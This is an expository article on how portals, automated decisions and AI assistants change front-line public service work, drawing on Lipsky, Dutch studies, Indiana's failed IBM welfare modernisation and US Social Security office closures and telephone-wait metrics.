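# Automated public services and front-line civil servants: what changes when portals and AI replace the counter

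## From the office counter to the AI assistant

Automated public services are benefits, licences and official advice that governments deliver through websites, computer-made decisions and AI systems, where people once dealt with an official in an office. In the 1960s, agencies began using computers to store files and print letters. Software later took over many of the decisions, and language models can now handle part of the conversation with citizens. Work changes most for front-line officials, such as benefit clerks and licensing staff, who deal with citizens directly and apply rules to their cases. Researchers call them street-level bureaucrats, a term from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky.

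### What front-line officials decide

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that teachers, police officers, lower-court judges and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out, because their decisions over thousands of cases add up to the policy the public receives. A legislature sets the level of a benefit and the categories of people who qualify, but an official decides whether the person at the counter fits a category, which papers count as proof and how long the matter takes.

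Discretion is the freedom to choose between outcomes when the rules do not settle a case, and Lipsky thought it very hard to remove. Some situations are too complicated for anyone to write instructions in advance. Others require someone to consider the individual, because the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Adding rules does little to reduce discretion. The regulations of American welfare departments were so long and changed so often that staff could not enforce them all and had to choose which ones to apply.

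Officials also ration free services when demand exceeds what the staff can handle. Waiting, confusing jargon and procedures, and sometimes humiliation hold demand down. One New York City welfare office closed its doors at noon because its staff could not process more applicants in an eight-hour day. At seven centres, the city cut its acceptance rate for new welfare cases by 17 percent by scrutinising applications more closely and requiring more documents. In one legal aid programme, about 40 percent of eligible clients with an appointment for the following week did not return for it.

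Front-line staff can use their discretion to show mercy. American veterans' hospitals could once treat only patients they admitted, except for tests before an expected admission. Lipsky infers that doctors used this exception as a pretext to treat people who needed care but not a bed. When the hospitals introduced a proper outpatient programme, the number of patients under the old exception at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months, and 51 people transferred directly to the new programme.

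In Boston, many housing staff used the same freedom to keep favouring elderly, poor white tenants. In 1968 the city's housing authority tried to integrate its projects racially by requiring staff to offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, but the plan did not work. Staff told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing in the chaos and managers failed to report vacancies.

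### From the street to the screen to the system

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened to this freedom when the Dutch government began using computers. Officials who awarded student grants used to know most of their applicants. They phoned students to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept no proper accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

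The office began using computers in the mid-1960s. To automate one step, it had to standardise the one before, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and most of the remaining staff typed data from forms into the computer. A person judged an application only if the student lodged an objection. Once students could enter their own data, the agency no longer needed the typists either, and it moved towards a system-level bureaucracy. In this kind of bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, while staff design systems, manage production or deal with complaints.

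Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could lower a fine if the driver convincingly showed that a road sign was missing. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate, a computer sent out a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed such reductions.

Statutes contain vague terms and software needs exact ones, so the designers and legal staff who turn a law into decision trees now settle questions that officials used to settle case by case. Designers of the student grant system, for example, had to translate the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer who misreads a rule harms everyone the software covers, not just the people one clerk would have served, but a single change to the code can also correct the error for all later applicants.

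Bovens and Zouridis see real gains in automation, such as decisions that do not depend on whether an official saw the applicant arrive by car. They cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system fully supported them. Most errors in that research arose where the system covered only part of the decision and officials trusted it too much, so the half-automated office may be the worst of the three arrangements. Bovens and Zouridis worry most about rigidity, because even an impartial program produces arbitrary results when it has no field for a relevant fact. They propose hardship clauses, parliamentary review of how designers translate laws into software, and publication of the decision trees.

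The theory applies to agencies that process large numbers of similar cases under if-then rules, and Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report a study by Jorna and Wagenaar in which front-line discretion survived automation but became harder to see. They think most discretion has moved to software developers and data analysts. In 2014 a computer made 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the ageing software around them.

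Zouridis and colleagues also credit automation with removing the prejudices of individual officials. It does remove a clerk's dislike of an accent, but the rule being automated can itself discriminate. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

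### One claim, four arrangements

An invented claim shows what the change means for a citizen. Rosa, a cleaner, applies for help with her rent. Tenants qualify if their earnings averaged less than 1,500 a month over the past three months, and the regulations count money in the month it was earned. Rosa earned 1,300 in each of those months, but in the third her employer also paid her 900 in wages owed from the year before. Her payslips therefore show 1,300, 1,300 and 2,200, an average of 1,600. Under the regulations the 900 belongs to the previous year, so her average is 1,300 and she qualifies. She has also lost one payslip, and the regulations allow other satisfactory evidence but don't define it.

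At a counter, the official reads Rosa's payslips, asks about the unusual month and hears about the back pay. If either of them notices a mistake, the official can correct it on the spot. The official can also accept a bank statement in place of a lost payslip. But a tired or hostile official can send Rosa home to look for the payslip instead. She may never learn that the clerk at the next window would have accepted the bank statement, and a supervisor has no file to check.

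**An online form with an official behind it** is the usual setup for a portal, a website where people apply, report changes and upload documents. Rosa types 2,200 into the box for the third month. The official sees three numbers and a proposed refusal. Only the uploaded payslip mentions back pay, so the official can notice the mistake by opening the attachment, and can correct it if the software permits an override. Rosa learns the decision when the letter comes. The lost payslip may do more damage, because if the form requires three uploads, she can't submit it and no official learns that she tried.

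**An automated decision** is one with legal or financial effect that a computer system makes without an official judging the individual case. Here software takes the 2,200 in earnings that Rosa's employer reported to the tax authority, calculates 1,600 and issues a refusal. She needs no payslips, which is a gain for most applicants. But only Rosa is well placed to notice the error, and only if the letter shows the calculation and she knows the rule about back pay. Agencies also relied on citizens to report wrong data in the Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe. If Rosa objects, an official can correct the decision, but the correction may not reach every month or agency affected. Some of the Dutch software had difficulty applying a correction to past months, and one agency's decisions fed straight into the decisions of others. The designer who chose the tax records could fix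 the fault for everyone with back pay, but only after learning of it.

An **AI assistant** answers questions in ordinary language using a language model, which is software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. If Rosa asks it whether she qualifies, a good reply includes a question about the high month, as a good clerk's would. A bad reply would be that she earns too much. She then doesn't apply, so she gets no decision letter and has nothing to appeal. The mistake goes uncorrected unless she checks elsewhere or the agency reads the assistant's transcripts.

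An AI agent is also built on a language model, but it takes actions too, such as filling in forms or changing records. An agent working for Rosa could enter 1,300 and attach an explanation. One working for the agency could write to her employer and amend the file, or put the wrong figure into several records before anyone looked. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore argue that officials need to be able to watch and interrupt an agent while it runs, because checking its results afterwards comes too late. They add that a language model's explanation may not match the real basis of its output, and that the model's developer, the platform provider and the agency each control only part of the result. Rosa could get a fluent but wrong explanation and have trouble finding out who is responsible for it. Agents also make small choices about what to include and how to present it. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues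 (2026) point out in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that these choices bring discretion into the software itself.

### What a claim costs, and which errors show

Every version of Rosa's claim costs her some effort, and for many people the effort decides whether they finish. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide what it costs a citizen to deal with the state into three parts:

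- Learning costs are the work of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply.
- Compliance costs are the forms, the documents, the re-enrolments and the response to officials' demands.
- Psychological costs are the stigma of an unpopular programme, the stress of the process and the loss of control over one's own affairs.

A portal can save people a morning in a waiting room, but to use it they need a device, an internet connection and some confidence with forms.

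Burdens that look trivial to an administrator can have large effects, because people tend to put off present trouble even when the later benefit is much larger. Moynihan and colleagues cite surveys in which 43 percent of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American payment to low-paid workers, did not know it existed. Reminders from the tax authority raised take-up, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit, by 41 percent among those who had not claimed at first. Burdens can serve a legitimate purpose, because a programme for poor people has to establish who is poor. Governments can also use them to pursue policy quietly. In Wisconsin, the burden of enrolling in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, changed under three governors in line with their political philosophies.

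Any eligibility check can result in a wrongful payment to someone who is not entitled or a wrongful denial of someone who is. Many wrongful denials are procedural, meaning that the person loses the benefit over a missing form or a missed deadline without anyone having found them ineligible. Each recertification, the periodic check that a person still qualifies, is another chance for this to happen. Demanding more proof usually reduces wrongful payments but increases wrongful denials. Better information, such as a correct record of Rosa's back pay, can reduce both.

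Of the two errors, wrongful payment is easier to see. It leaves a name, an amount and a file, so auditors can sample payments, check them against the rules and calculate the value of the mistakes. A formal refusal also leaves a file, but someone who abandoned the form halfway, hung up after an hour or believed a wrong answer may leave nothing to sample. Lipsky warned that an agency's client numbers reflect the agency more than they reflect need. In a Detroit survey he cites, just over 1 percent of residents said they needed a lawyer for a domestic matter, yet about 40 percent of the clients of legal aid and neighbourhood law offices had first come about one.

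To count the missing people, researchers have to estimate how many qualify and compare that figure with the number who receive the benefit. Moynihan and colleagues collected American estimates, now more than a decade old, that put take-up near 100 percent for Social Security (the public pension), about two-thirds for food stamps, and 30 to 60 percent for unemployment insurance. The wide range for unemployment insurance suggests how hard it is to count people who never appear. Because they are hard to count, an agency that publishes an error rate only for payments can improve its record by making claims harder to complete.

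### Four yardsticks

A fair test compares each automated system with the human service it replaced, so it has to assess Boston's housing staff as well as the veterans' doctors. The same four criteria apply to the system and the staff in every case.

**Access** is whether entitled people get the benefit, and how much time, effort and stress claiming it involves. Take-up is the best single measure. Waiting times and unfinished applications are useful measures where nobody has estimated take-up.

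**Errors** means wrongful denials and wrongful payments together, since reducing one may have increased the other.

**Accountability** is a citizen's ability to learn why a decision was made, to have it corrected and to have someone answer for it.

**Treatment of citizens** is whether people experience respect and fairness on the way to a decision. According to the social psychology that Moynihan and colleagues draw on, people care about the process at least as much as the outcome, which is a reason both to measure treatment and to keep it separate from the other three. Lipsky cites a study of walk-in mental health clinics in which applicants were at first satisfied with almost any response from the staff, as long as the contact felt comfortable.

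## Indiana, 2007 to 2009: caseworkers replaced by call centres and online forms

Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's welfare system the worst in America, with some justification. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Not Block Welfare Modernization in Indiana*, which supported his reform, two-thirds of recipients rated the service below average and 48 percent had difficulty reaching a caseworker. One caseworker had colluded with members of a church to defraud the state of $62,000. But Indiana's food stamp error rates in 2007 were only slightly above the national average, and lower than those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

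In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and its partners. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), they were to let people apply online or by phone, replace paper files, fight fraud and cut administrative costs. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Claimants no longer had a caseworker, but people still read the forms and state officials had the final say on who qualified, so the decisions were not automated in the strict sense.

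### What changed for a claimant

Under the old system, each caseworker had a list of families, met them face to face and guided them through the whole application. Under the new one, as The Nation described it, people applied online, faxed in their documents and then had an interview with a private call-centre worker. A computer split each case into tasks and put them in a statewide queue. Claimants spoke to a different operator every time they called, and many operators lacked adequate training.

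*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how this change led to lost benefits. Without steady guidance, people made more mistakes on their forms. Staff often assumed that a mistake was the claimant's fault and treated it as a refusal to cooperate, and a single missing document was enough for a denial. With the move to electronic files, people also had to resubmit documents that the old offices had held on paper.

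Often the claimant had sent the document and the agency had mislaid it. Wu and Meyer take their figures from *Automating Inequality*, a 2018 book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, which reports that about 11,000 documents were unprocessed in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 were missing by early 2009. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. In its later lawsuit against IBM, the state described a woman who missed her recertification interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She rang the call centre to explain, but still lost her Medicaid and then her food stamps.

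Some call-centre workers were so far behind that they recommended denials early to make their work look prompt. Applicants then had to reapply or appeal, and either could take months. The contract may have encouraged this. IBM owed the state damages when it missed targets for speed, but the penalties for inaccurate processing were to begin only once the system ran in every county, which never happened.

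The state started in October 2007 with 12 fairly rural counties and avoided the most populous ones. Problems appeared immediately, but it added 27 more counties in March 2008 and another 20 in May. In December 2008 Daniels called the system "far better than what preceded it". The state halted the rollout the next month, when the system covered 59 of Indiana's 92 counties and 48 percent of its caseload. In March 2009 the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems, and in December it ended the contract. *Caseworkers vs Computers* (Eubanks, 2013) describes the hybrid system that followed, which kept online applications but had staff determine eligibility in person.

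### Counting the people who left the rolls

Because the rollout stopped partway, Indiana had two groups of counties with the same laws and benefits but different ways of claiming them. Wu and Meyer used this difference to estimate how the new system affected enrolment in three programmes: food stamps (now called SNAP), Medicaid, and TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children. They linked the state's monthly records on nearly 3 million recipients to federal tax data on earlier incomes.

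Counties that received the system were poorer and more rural than the others, so comparing their enrolment directly would mislead. Wu and Meyer instead compared changes in enrolment, a method known as difference-in-differences. If food stamp rolls grew by 12 percent in counties with caseworkers and stayed flat in counties with call centres, the missing growth counts as a loss. This matters for Indiana because the recession was pushing enrolment up. In the counties that switched in 2008, the share of people on food stamps fell by 3 percent or less in the first six months, but this understates the loss because the share was rising fast elsewhere.

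The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that enrolment in both groups would have moved in the same way without IBM's system. Nobody can observe that directly, but Wu and Meyer found that food stamp enrolment in the two groups had moved almost in step over the 18 years before the rollout, through recessions and recoveries. They left out the state's two largest counties, which include Indianapolis and part of the Chicago area, because no county in the other group resembled them.

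One year after a county switched, its food stamp enrolment was 15 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, its TANF enrolment 24 percent lower and its Medicaid enrolment 4 percent lower. The Medicaid figure is the least certain. The state switched whole regions at once, and when Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the average Medicaid loss over three years was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The losses in food stamps and TANF remained, but with less certainty.

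### Why cash aid lost the most

The same call centres served TANF, food stamps and Medicaid, but TANF lost six times as large a share of its recipients as Medicaid. Much of the difference came from how often people had to prove they were still eligible. Medicaid recipients typically recertified once a year, food stamp recipients every six to twelve months, and TANF recipients every six months. TANF recipients also had to report every change of income in between. The monthly share of people leaving the programme rose by about 1.05 percentage points in TANF and 0.74 in food stamps, but hardly at all in Medicaid. The number of people joining fell similarly in all three.

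TANF recipients are poorer on average than Medicaid recipients and may cope less well with a bad system. To test whether this explained the larger fall in TANF enrolment, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been on all three programmes just before the rollout. Over the next three years, TANF enrolment in this group fell by 11.5 percent and food stamp enrolment by 4.2 percent, while Medicaid enrolment barely moved. Since these were the same people, their poverty cannot explain the difference. The programmes' rules probably can, along with the help available. Hospitals and doctors have a financial reason to get uninsured patients onto Medicaid, but no one has a comparable reason to help people get TANF.

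In the long run the pattern reversed. TANF enrolment recovered completely within six years of the first rollout, while Medicaid enrolment was still 2 percent lower four years after IBM's system had ended. Wu and Meyer attribute the TANF recovery to turnover, because time limits on the benefit meant that most recipients from 2007 would have left by then anyway, and new families replaced them. People stay on Medicaid much longer (76 percent of new recipients are still enrolled after a year, against 30 percent in TANF), so a gap in its rolls may take longer to fill. Some people may also have stopped trying to enrol after a bad experience. Wu and Meyer leave the cause of the lasting Medicaid decline to later research.

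### Who dropped out

Economists have long disagreed about whom a burdensome process keeps out. Some think it usefully screens out the people who need the money least, because they won't bother with the forms. Others think it stops the people who need the money most, because they are more likely to be ill, poorly educated or overwhelmed. Wu and Meyer found both effects in Indiana, at different stages.

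People who joined the food stamp programme under the new system had incomes 8.9 percent lower, averaged over 2005 to 2007, than new recipients would otherwise have had, and their disability rate was 6.7 percent higher, so the people missing from the intake were better off. But those who left the programme were also poorer than usual, with earlier incomes 7.9 percent lower and a disability rate 5.1 percent higher. Wu and Meyer suggest that a burden drives away both the least needy and the neediest, but at different times. People with a modest, temporary need are most likely to face it when applying, while the neediest stay on benefits for years and so face it mainly at recertification.

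An average can hide this. In an invented county, poorer households live on $6,000 a year and better-off ones on $14,000. With caseworkers, 100 households would join a programme this year, 40 of them poorer, and 100 would renew, 70 of them poorer. After a call centre replaces the caseworkers, 20 of the better-off households decide at application that the benefit isn't worth the trouble, and 20 of the poorer ones lose it at recertification over missing papers.

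| | Households with caseworkers | Average income | Households with call centre | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined this year | 100 | $10,800 | 80 | $10,000 |
| Renewed | 100 | $8,400 | 80 | $9,000 |
| Whole programme | 200 | $9,600 | 160 | $9,500 |

Twenty of the 110 poorer households had lost their benefit, but an official who looked only at the bottom row would see average income fall by $100 and might conclude that the money was now going to slightly needier people. Indiana's averages moved in the same direction. People on food stamps under the new system had earlier incomes 2.8 percent lower, on average, than those of the people expected to be on food stamps without it.

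Losing better-off applicants may have had some benefit. The share of food stamp cases with overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, and Wu and Meyer think some of the people deterred were ineligible. That evidence covers the whole state, so it cannot show whether the fall happened in the counties with call centres. The increase in wrongful denials mainly affected needier people, and Wu and Meyer doubt that the trade-off was worthwhile.

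### How much of the damage came from automation

The system was outsourced to IBM, expanded in a hurry and launched just before a recession and a series of floods. The recession alone cannot explain the results, since the counties with caseworkers went through it too, and unemployment changed similarly in both groups. Excluding the 26 worst-flooded counties made little difference to the results, and neither did adding counties across the state border to the comparison.

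Wu and Meyer also checked programmes that IBM did not run. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare barely changed, as expected. Enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 2 to 3 percent. Wu and Meyer suggest that caseworkers may previously have told people about the programme, or the two groups of counties may have differed in some way that the study missed. The drop is small compared with the 15 percent fall in food stamps.

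The recession could still have made a weak system worse by flooding its phone lines. The state also expanded IBM's workload eleven times, and a new health insurance plan drew far more applicants than officials had forecast. The estimates therefore reflect remote processing under severe strain. Outsourcing alone is harder to blame, because under the contract IBM also helped process claims under the old procedures throughout Indiana, including in the counties that never switched. The counties that switched differed from the rest mainly in how claims were handled.

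Some of the harm could be reversed without bringing back the caseworkers. Food stamp enrolment began to recover around the time of a corrective plan in July 2009. IBM still ran the system then, and was adding staff and improving the technology. But that September, the head of the state agency said applications were moving no faster.

Other states had already moved unemployment insurance claims to the phone and the internet without losing claimants. In *Does Inconvenience Explain Low Take-Up*, Ebenstein and Stange (2010) studied the years 1989 to 2006, when the share of claims filed in person fell from nearly all to 13 percent. In one survey, claimants estimated that filing took 11 minutes by phone and 61 minutes at an office. Because states made the change in different years, Ebenstein and Stange could compare early and late adopters, much as Wu and Meyer compared counties. They found no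 change in the share of unemployed people receiving the benefit, and could rule out an increase of more than about 6 percent. States that also closed their offices cut payroll costs by about 12 percent.

So remote filing did little harm there, but it did not bring in eligible people who had not been claiming either. Ebenstein and Stange suspected that many of them did not know they qualified. McQuillan and Moore (2026), in *Barriers to Benefits*, have since tested this in an experiment with 50,000 people who were probably unemployed. Letters explaining the benefit raised both applications and receipt, especially among low-wage workers, though the agencies also rejected a larger share of applicants. Electronic filing can raise take-up in some cases. Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches, cited by Ebenstein and Stange, found that electronic filing of state taxes greatly increased participation in the Earned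 Income Tax Credit.

An unemployment claim that takes 11 minutes is much easier to move to the phone than a welfare application. Indiana's applicants had to list every source of income and every expense, prove them with documents, attend an interview and do most of it again within a year. A caseworker who knows the case is more useful in a process like that. In Ebenstein and Stange's data, take-up among people they estimated to be eligible was about 6 percentage points lower after the offices closed, so the closures may have done some harm. The estimate is rough, and the closing of Social Security offices provides a better test.

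The harm in Indiana most likely came from the combination of no caseworker, no tolerance for mistakes and too few people answering the phone. Wu and Meyer cannot separate the effects of the three, because every county that switched got them together. The online forms themselves seem much less likely to have caused the harm, and Indiana kept them when it brought local staff back. By 2016 every American state offered food stamp applicants an online application, a call centre or a telephone interview.

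### The state and IBM in court

Indiana and IBM sued each other on the same day in May 2010. The state wanted more than $170 million and IBM more than $52 million. After a six-week trial, Judge David Dreyer ruled for IBM in 2012 but thought that neither side deserved to win. He described the project as "a perfect storm of misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition" (Law360, 2012).

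Higher courts sided with the state. In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court held that IBM's failures together amounted to a material breach, serious enough to justify ending the contract. IBM was not excused for missing deadlines because it had paid damages for them. Nor could it rely on the recession or the floods, because it had not used the contract's procedures for either. IBM executives had admitted that the state had reason to be dissatisfied.

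The Indiana Supreme Court settled the final amount in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019). IBM owed $128 million in damages, less about $49.5 million that the state owed it for equipment and subcontracts, leaving roughly $78 million. Most of the damages covered the extra cost of the hybrid system. Justice Geoffrey Slaughter dissented on this point, arguing that IBM had never agreed to build a system with local offices and that the state was now better off than if IBM had done its job. The award, made nearly ten years after the contract ended, compensated the state but not the claimants who had lost benefits, who were not parties to the case.

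### "Failure to cooperate"

Claimants had brought their own case in 2008, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, over the letters telling people they had lost or failed to get a benefit. Each letter gave the name of the programme and a standard reason, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income", without specifying which payslip or bank statement was missing. Someone who had sent everything could not tell whether the agency had lost a page, misread one or wanted something else.

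The state replied that applicants could work out the problem by comparing the letter with a form they had already received, which listed the documents they needed. The Indiana Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). It held that a letter must give the individual facts behind a denial, because otherwise people cannot judge whether the agency is right or prepare an appeal. The court called leaving applicants to deduce the reason "no process at all" and ruled that the letters violated the constitutional right to due process.

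An agency can send bad letters without a call centre, and the ruling also covered counties that did not have IBM's system. But claimants with a caseworker could ask her what was missing, while the others had only the letter and a toll-free number that might go unanswered.

The claimants also argued that federal law allowed the state to deny food stamps only to people who had refused to cooperate, but the court held that failing to supply the papers was enough. Procedural denials therefore remained lawful as long as the letter explained them. In the 2020s, such denials ended Medicaid coverage on a much larger scale.

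Sheila Perdue, who gave the case its name, has severe hearing loss. When her benefits came up for recertification, she could not follow the telephone interview and asked for one in person, but the interviewer refused. She took her papers to a help centre, where nobody helped her, and filled in the forms as well as she could. According to the ACLU of Indiana, she received a notice months later ending her benefits for failure to cooperate. The court ruled that the agency had to make reasonable adjustments for her disability but could choose how, and it struck down the part of a lower court's order requiring a caseworker or case management. The hybrid system was in place by the time of the ruling, but the ACLU's lawyer told the Indianapolis Business Journal that the problem with the notices persisted.

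## US Social Security: closed field offices and an automated telephone line

Indiana changed its staffing, paperwork and telephone service all at once, so its enrolment losses had several possible causes. The effect of office closures is easier to isolate at the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays public pensions and disability benefits. Between 2000 and the mid-2010s, it closed 118 local field offices while the rules and forms stayed the same across the country. Since 2025 it has cut staff and moved much of its telephone work to an automated system, though its commissioner says that no field office has closed.

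### Disability claims after an office closed

Americans who are too ill to work can claim two disability benefits from the SSA. One is for people with a work history, and the other, Supplemental Security Income, is for people with little money. Field office staff check the work history or the income, help with long forms about treatment and past jobs, and gather medical records. A state office, not the field office, decides who is disabled, and it carries on as before when a field office closes.

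The SSA tended to close offices in areas with fewer people and fewer applications, so Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Among the offices that eventually closed, nothing they measured consistently predicted which would close first. Applications in the two groups had moved in parallel before the closures.

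After a field office closed, disability benefit applications in the surrounding area fell by 10 percent, and the number of people who went on to receive benefits fell by 16 percent. Both were still down two years later.

In the comparison areas, an average zip code had about 40 applications a quarter, of which about 22, or 55 percent, succeeded. A closing reduced applications by 3.3 and successful claims by 2.6 per zip code each quarter. Nearly four in five of the missing applications would therefore have succeeded, compared with about 55 percent if the closings had put off applicants at random, so the people who gave up had better claims than the average applicant.

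This reasoning assumes that people who still applied had the same chance of approval as before. Deshpande and Li think they did, because a closing reduced a state office's caseload by less than 2 percent and gave its examiners no reason to become stricter. They can't rule out that people with less help left medical conditions off their forms and lost claims they would have won. In that case too, the closings would have kept benefits from people who would otherwise have received them.

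Applications fell most among people with moderately severe conditions. They fell by 34 percent among those whom the state would refuse at first but accept on appeal, and by 17 percent among those it would accept at once but whose health might improve. They fell by only 3.3 percent among the most severely ill and 4.8 percent among people the state would never accept. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the researchers' explanation is that both of these groups give up little by spending time on a claim, the most severely ill because of poor health and those who would never be accepted because of poor skills.

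Applications fell by 14 percent among people who had not finished high school and by 5 percent among college graduates. They also fell more among people with very low earnings than among those who had earned over $25,000 a year. In Indiana, by contrast, the people missing at the application stage were better off than average. The difference may be that a disability claim demands more skill than a food stamp claim, which would make it hardest for people with the least education.

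Online forms made up for little of this. Online applications rose by 14 percent after a closing, but only 7.5 percent of applicants in the comparison areas filed online. Supplemental Security Income had no online application until 2017, after the study period. Adult applications for it fell by 14 percent, compared with 7 percent for the work-history benefit, which people could already apply for online. A closing today might therefore do less harm, although the smaller fall may also be because people claiming the work-history benefit are better off and may find other help more easily.

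### Why crowding mattered more than travel

Closing a field office added about 10 minutes to the drive to the nearest office and 37 minutes to the trip by public transport. It also sent more people to the remaining offices. Walk-in visitors there waited 4.8 minutes longer, staff took 3.4 more days to process an application, and the number of applications that took over 40 days rose by 70 percent.

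Deshpande and Li separated the effects of crowding and travel by using differences between the offices that people had to switch to, since some were far away but quick and others were nearby but already slow. Each extra day of processing time reduced applications by 1.8 percentage points, and each extra kilometre of driving reduced them by 0.1. After multiplying these effects by the changes in processing time and distance, they attributed 54 percent of the lost applications to crowding and 4 percent to distance. The other 42 percent came from other difficulties of switching offices, such as finding the new one or losing staff who knew the local doctors and schools. Processing time is a proxy for all crowding, including hurried or poor help, which nobody recorded.

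Neighbouring areas are a simpler comparison because their own office stayed open. Nobody there had to travel further, but the office now also served people who would have used the closed one. Applications in these areas fell by 4.6 percent and successful claims by 9.3 percent. One likely reason is that more people contacted their local office by phone than in person, and an overloaded office is slow for callers as well as visitors, while a long drive deters only visitors.

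The SSA had tried to prevent the crowding by offering staff from closed offices jobs at others nearby. Staff per resident at the nearest open office rose by 30 percent, but the queues still grew. Deshpande and Li suggest that transferred employees needed time to learn new procedures and make local contacts, and that some specialised in one benefit but moved to an office that mostly dealt with the other.

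Most of the SSA's savings came from rent. Deshpande and Li estimated that the 118 closings cost society $1.2 billion more than they saved, with costs 5.4 times as large as benefits. But if only the most severely disabled are considered deserving of help, the closings were a net gain, because most of those people applied anyway.

Service could be slow even at the offices that stayed open. Deshpande and Li quote a writer in The Atlantic who, during her own disability claim, often spent 45 minutes on hold and twice stood in line for more than three hours.

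### Fewer staff and a new telephone system

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pushed out more than 7,400 employees in 2025, including 1,387 contact representatives, who deal with the public, according to Alms (2026) in *Senate Democrats push Social Security on employee reassignments to phone line*. In a letter to Senator Collins, the agency said its full-time permanent staff fell 15 percent, from 56,645 to 48,430, while field office staff fell only 5 percent. Field office losses varied by location. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a think tank critical of the cuts, counted 40 states where the SSA's total staff shrank by more than 10 percent in a year.

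The SSA has used the new telephone system for its national 800 number since August 2024, before the cuts began. The best evidence on what changed for callers is *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General. Senator Elizabeth Warren requested the audit, which covers the line's performance in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

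The old phone system could hold about 12,000 calls before callers heard a busy message, while some queues in the new one hold up to 40,000. A chatbot on the line answers 74 common questions. Callers can use other automated services at any hour to confirm what benefit they receive, check the status of a claim or order a replacement Medicare card. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025.

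The published average wait fell over the same year, in two stages.

| Month | Callers served | Published average wait | Employees available for the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 4.6 million | 12.7 minutes | 4,672 |
| January 2025 | 7.1 million | 29.7 minutes | 4,518 |
| May 2025 | 5.1 million | 11.6 minutes | 4,099 |
| June 2025 | 4.9 million | 13.3 minutes | 4,052 |
| July 2025 | 5.3 million | 7.5 minutes | 5,032 |
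| September 2025 | 5.1 million | 7.0 minutes | 4,899 |

Between January and May the wait fell by more than half, to about its October level, while the number of employees shrank. Automation may have helped, but so did the end of a rush of calls. A new law had changed the benefits of more than 3 million people, many of whom called in the first months of the year.

The second fall came in July, when the SSA began assigning about 1,000 field office employees to the telephone line each day. On those days they do none of their usual work, including serving visitors. Some of the time that callers saved may therefore have been added to waits in the offices. SSA managers told the auditors that they were watching for this and had found no major problems, but the auditors did not examine the field offices.

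### A wait of seven minutes or fifty

The SSA's main published measure of telephone waits, the "average speed of answer", was 7 minutes in September 2025. But callers who stayed on the line until an employee answered waited 19 minutes on average that month, and those who asked for a callback waited about 62. The published figure is lower than both because the SSA counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes.

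Over the whole fiscal year, employees made 23.8 million callbacks and answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold. Callbacks were 72 percent of the 33.1 million calls that reached an employee. Applying those shares to September's waiting times gives two very different averages.

| How callbacks count | Calculation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| As zero | (9.3 × 19 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1 | about 5 minutes |
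| In full | (9.3 × 19 + 23.8 × 62) ÷ 33.1 | about 50 minutes |

These calculations combine shares for the full year with times for one month, so neither result is exact for September. The first is slightly below the published 7 minutes, perhaps because a larger share of callers stayed on hold that month. Time on hold also counts for people who turn down the first callback and accept a later one.

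The gap was similar over the full year. Callers who stayed on hold waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, and the auditors put the average wait for a callback at 108.6 minutes. The combined average was about 95 minutes, while the published measure was about 15.

Fifty minutes overstates the burden in September, because people waiting for a callback can do other things. Waiting is still some burden, though, because the SSA does not tell people how long they will wait and gives up after three unanswered attempts. It also cancels any callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day, so those people have to call again.

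The measure can also improve even when nobody gets through sooner. If 100 callers hold for 20 minutes each, the average is 20 minutes. If 75 of them accept callbacks that come an hour later, the average falls to 5 minutes.

All three waits became shorter during the year. Time on hold fell from 51 minutes in October 2024 to 19 in September 2025, and the wait for a callback fell from 109 minutes to 62. The published average therefore reflects the direction of change fairly well, but it is a poor measure of how long it takes to reach a person.

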